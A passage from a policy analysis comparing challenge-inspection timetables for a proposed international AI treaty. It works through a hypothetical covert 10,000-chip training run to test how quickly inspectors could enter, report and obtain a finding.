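- A Global AI Monitoring Network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or at a member's request, and would visit the largest facilities routinely.
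- Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, with no need for a government to accuse anyone.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic triggers because governments tend not to request challenge inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. Automatic triggers would also help with governments' fear of requesting an inspection that finds nothing, since no government would be staking its reputation on the result.

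The proposal sets no deadlines and does not say how unusual the activity must be to trigger an inspection, or whether a council could stop one. It lists calibrating the triggers as work still to do. The choice of data also matters. The people running a secret data centre would not volunteer readings, but the grid operator might notice its electricity use.

They estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. If an AI inspectorate copied those salaries and that limit, it might not have enough people who could make sense of a training log in 84 hours.

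Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, another team at the same sprint, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Who Watches?*. They found that international bodies ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification in the database, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen is a small number, and the database counts arrangements in treaties, whether or not any state has ever used them. For the near term, they recommend bilateral agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, with an international inspectorate to follow.

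Inspection by the parties themselves can also be fast if their inspectors stay at the site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out. Both versions of the MIRI draft include continuous monitoring at declared data centres, possibly with inspectors on site, so the deadlines for entry would matter mainly at undeclared sites.

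*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, took some of its principles from the Convention, so MIRI was not the first to use it as a model for AI. Daley considers an agreement between the United States and China under which each would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. He calls for evidence during training, a "rapid challenge process", and consequences agreed beforehand, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. He argues that an agreement that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. He does not say how many hours would be rapid enough.

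Daley also explains why faster and deeper inspections can make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors checking a training run may learn how a rival organises its laboratories, and better analysis lets them learn more from the same data. The inspected government then restricts access, which makes its rival more uncertain and more insistent on getting in. Agreeing in advance on what inspectors may take away would help more than a shorter deadline for entry, which does nothing about this problem.

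### A suspected run on 10,000 chips

Suppose one country sees an undeclared building in another that draws about 15 megawatts. It suspects that the building holds 10,000 H100 chips that are about to be used for a prohibited training run. Suppose the suspicion is correct and the run starts at hour 0. If the chips work at 40% utilisation, the run finishes around hour 70.

The table follows this case through the Convention's timetable, the November 2025 draft's, and a ten-day timetable made up for this comparison. Hour 0 is when the request arrives, except in the Convention column, where it is when the inspected state receives the minimum notice.

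| Step | Convention | November 2025 draft | Ten-day illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council's chance to stop the inspection ends | 12 hours after the request | No limit | Hour 12 |
| Inspectors enter | Hour 120 | 24 hours after both governments approve, or never | Hour 36 |
| Share of the run complete at entry | All of it | 34% at best | 51% |
| Inspection ends | Hour 204 | No limit | Hour 120 |
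| Preliminary report | About hour 300 | No limit | Hour 192 |
| Final report | Day 38 | No limit | After the vote |
| Finding | No limit | No limit | Hour 240 |

### The case under the Convention

Under the Convention's rules, the inspected state can keep the inspectors out until hour 120, about 50 hours after the run finishes. That gives the operator two days to copy the model elsewhere and delete the logs. The inspectors leave at hour 204. If they need a day to travel home and take the full 72 hours to write their preliminary report, it arrives around hour 300, on day 12. The final report follows around day 38.

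The inspectors will almost certainly have found the chips, but they may be unable to show what the chips did if the operator has destroyed the records. The Council could then make a finding on day 39 or spend a year discussing the report.

Under the Convention, inspectors would therefore enter too late to stop the training run, and the rules would not require anyone to answer the question the inspectors came to investigate.

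### The case under the November 2025 draft

Under the MIRI paper, the result depends on where the building is. If it is in a country that neither the United States nor China wants to protect, the two governments could approve an inspection on the first day. With immediate approval, inspectors would enter by hour 24, the fastest entry of the three timetables, when the run would be about a third complete.

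If the building were in China and the United States requested an inspection, China could refuse. The United States could ask for clarification instead, but China would have until hour 120 to reply, and the run would be over by then. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could request an inspection again, and China could refuse again. The same would apply to a Chinese request about a building in Texas.

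Suppose China did let the inspectors in. The draft sets no limit on how long they can stay and no deadline for their report. They would pass relevant information to the Council, where the United States would see it. If they had found 10,000 undeclared chips, the United States would know that China had broken the agreement, but the Council could not record the breach without China's vote. The United States would have to accept this or act alone, the choice the drafters hoped to postpone.

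The website version would work better here, since an American request would need only eight of 15 votes, but it would leave the timing to the Council. If its members took a week to decide and the inspectors entered a day later, the operator could have finished two prohibited runs and begun a third.

### The case in ten days

The ten-day illustration uses the red-light rule and gives every step a time limit: 12 hours to block the inspection, 24 to enter, 84 to inspect, 72 to report and 48 to decide. Suppose the council has 15 members and the two states in dispute cannot vote. It would then take ten of the other 13 votes to block the inspection and seven to make a finding.

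The request would also serve as notice to the inspected state, so the inspectors could travel while the council was voting. They would enter by hour 36 and leave by hour 120, when inspectors under the Convention might still be waiting to enter. In those 84 hours they could count the chips and go through any surviving logs. Council members would read the report by the end of day 8 and vote by the end of day 10.

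This timetable leaves out several things that could take up time in a real case.

| Left out | Time it could add |
|---|---|
| Assembling and flying in a team that is not on standby | 1 day |
| The team's journey home before it writes the report | 1 day |
| A dispute over the perimeter, under the Convention's rules | Up to 3 days |
| The inspected state's comments on a draft report | Up to 10 days, if the treaty copies the gap between the Convention's draft and final reports |
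| Rerunning declared work to check the logs | Days to weeks |
| A ruling by judges if the council cannot decide | 60 days |

Travel and a perimeter dispute would extend ten days to 15, and time for comments would bring the total to 25. Drafters could save some of this time by basing inspectors in several regions, so they arrive sooner, and by having them write the report in a hotel near the site. But the accused state should have some chance to correct mistakes before the council finds against it, so ten days is probably too short for any case where the facts are disputed.

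**The run may still finish.** Inspectors who enter at hour 36 would find this run only half complete because it began when the request arrived. But a government is more likely to become suspicious after a run has started, and a run that was already 34 hours old at the time of the request would end before inspectors entered. A preservation duty and an automatic halt would help more than faster entry. If an operator obeyed within an hour, a run that began with the request would be less than 2% complete, though a secret operator might not obey.

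**The evidence may not be ready.** Ten days is enough to establish that the building contains 10,000 undeclared chips. That is itself a violation under either MIRI version, so the council could make that finding on day 10. It is harder to establish whether the chips were used for a prohibited training run, and if the logs were missing, the council might have to leave that question until the final report. Drafters should therefore let the council vote on the two questions separately, so that doubts about the training don't delay a finding about the chips.

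**Governments may not be ready to vote.** Experts in each capital would have only 48 hours to study a technical report. The secretariat could send governments a short statement when the inspectors leave the site, with the chip count and a list of everything the inspectors requested but did not receive. Governments would then have five days to prepare instead of two. Some would still prefer not to vote. If neither answer had the support of at least seven of the 13, the halt would continue as a provisional order and the case would go to the judges, who would rule by day 70.

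Nobody has tested whether a team could reach an undeclared site within 36 hours of a request. The United States and China could test this before signing anything. MIRI imagines them moving towards a treaty in stages, including one in which they jointly test verification methods while negotiating limits on training. Each country could let the other send inspectors to one of its data centres at 36 hours' notice, and time how long the inspectors took to get in and count the chips.
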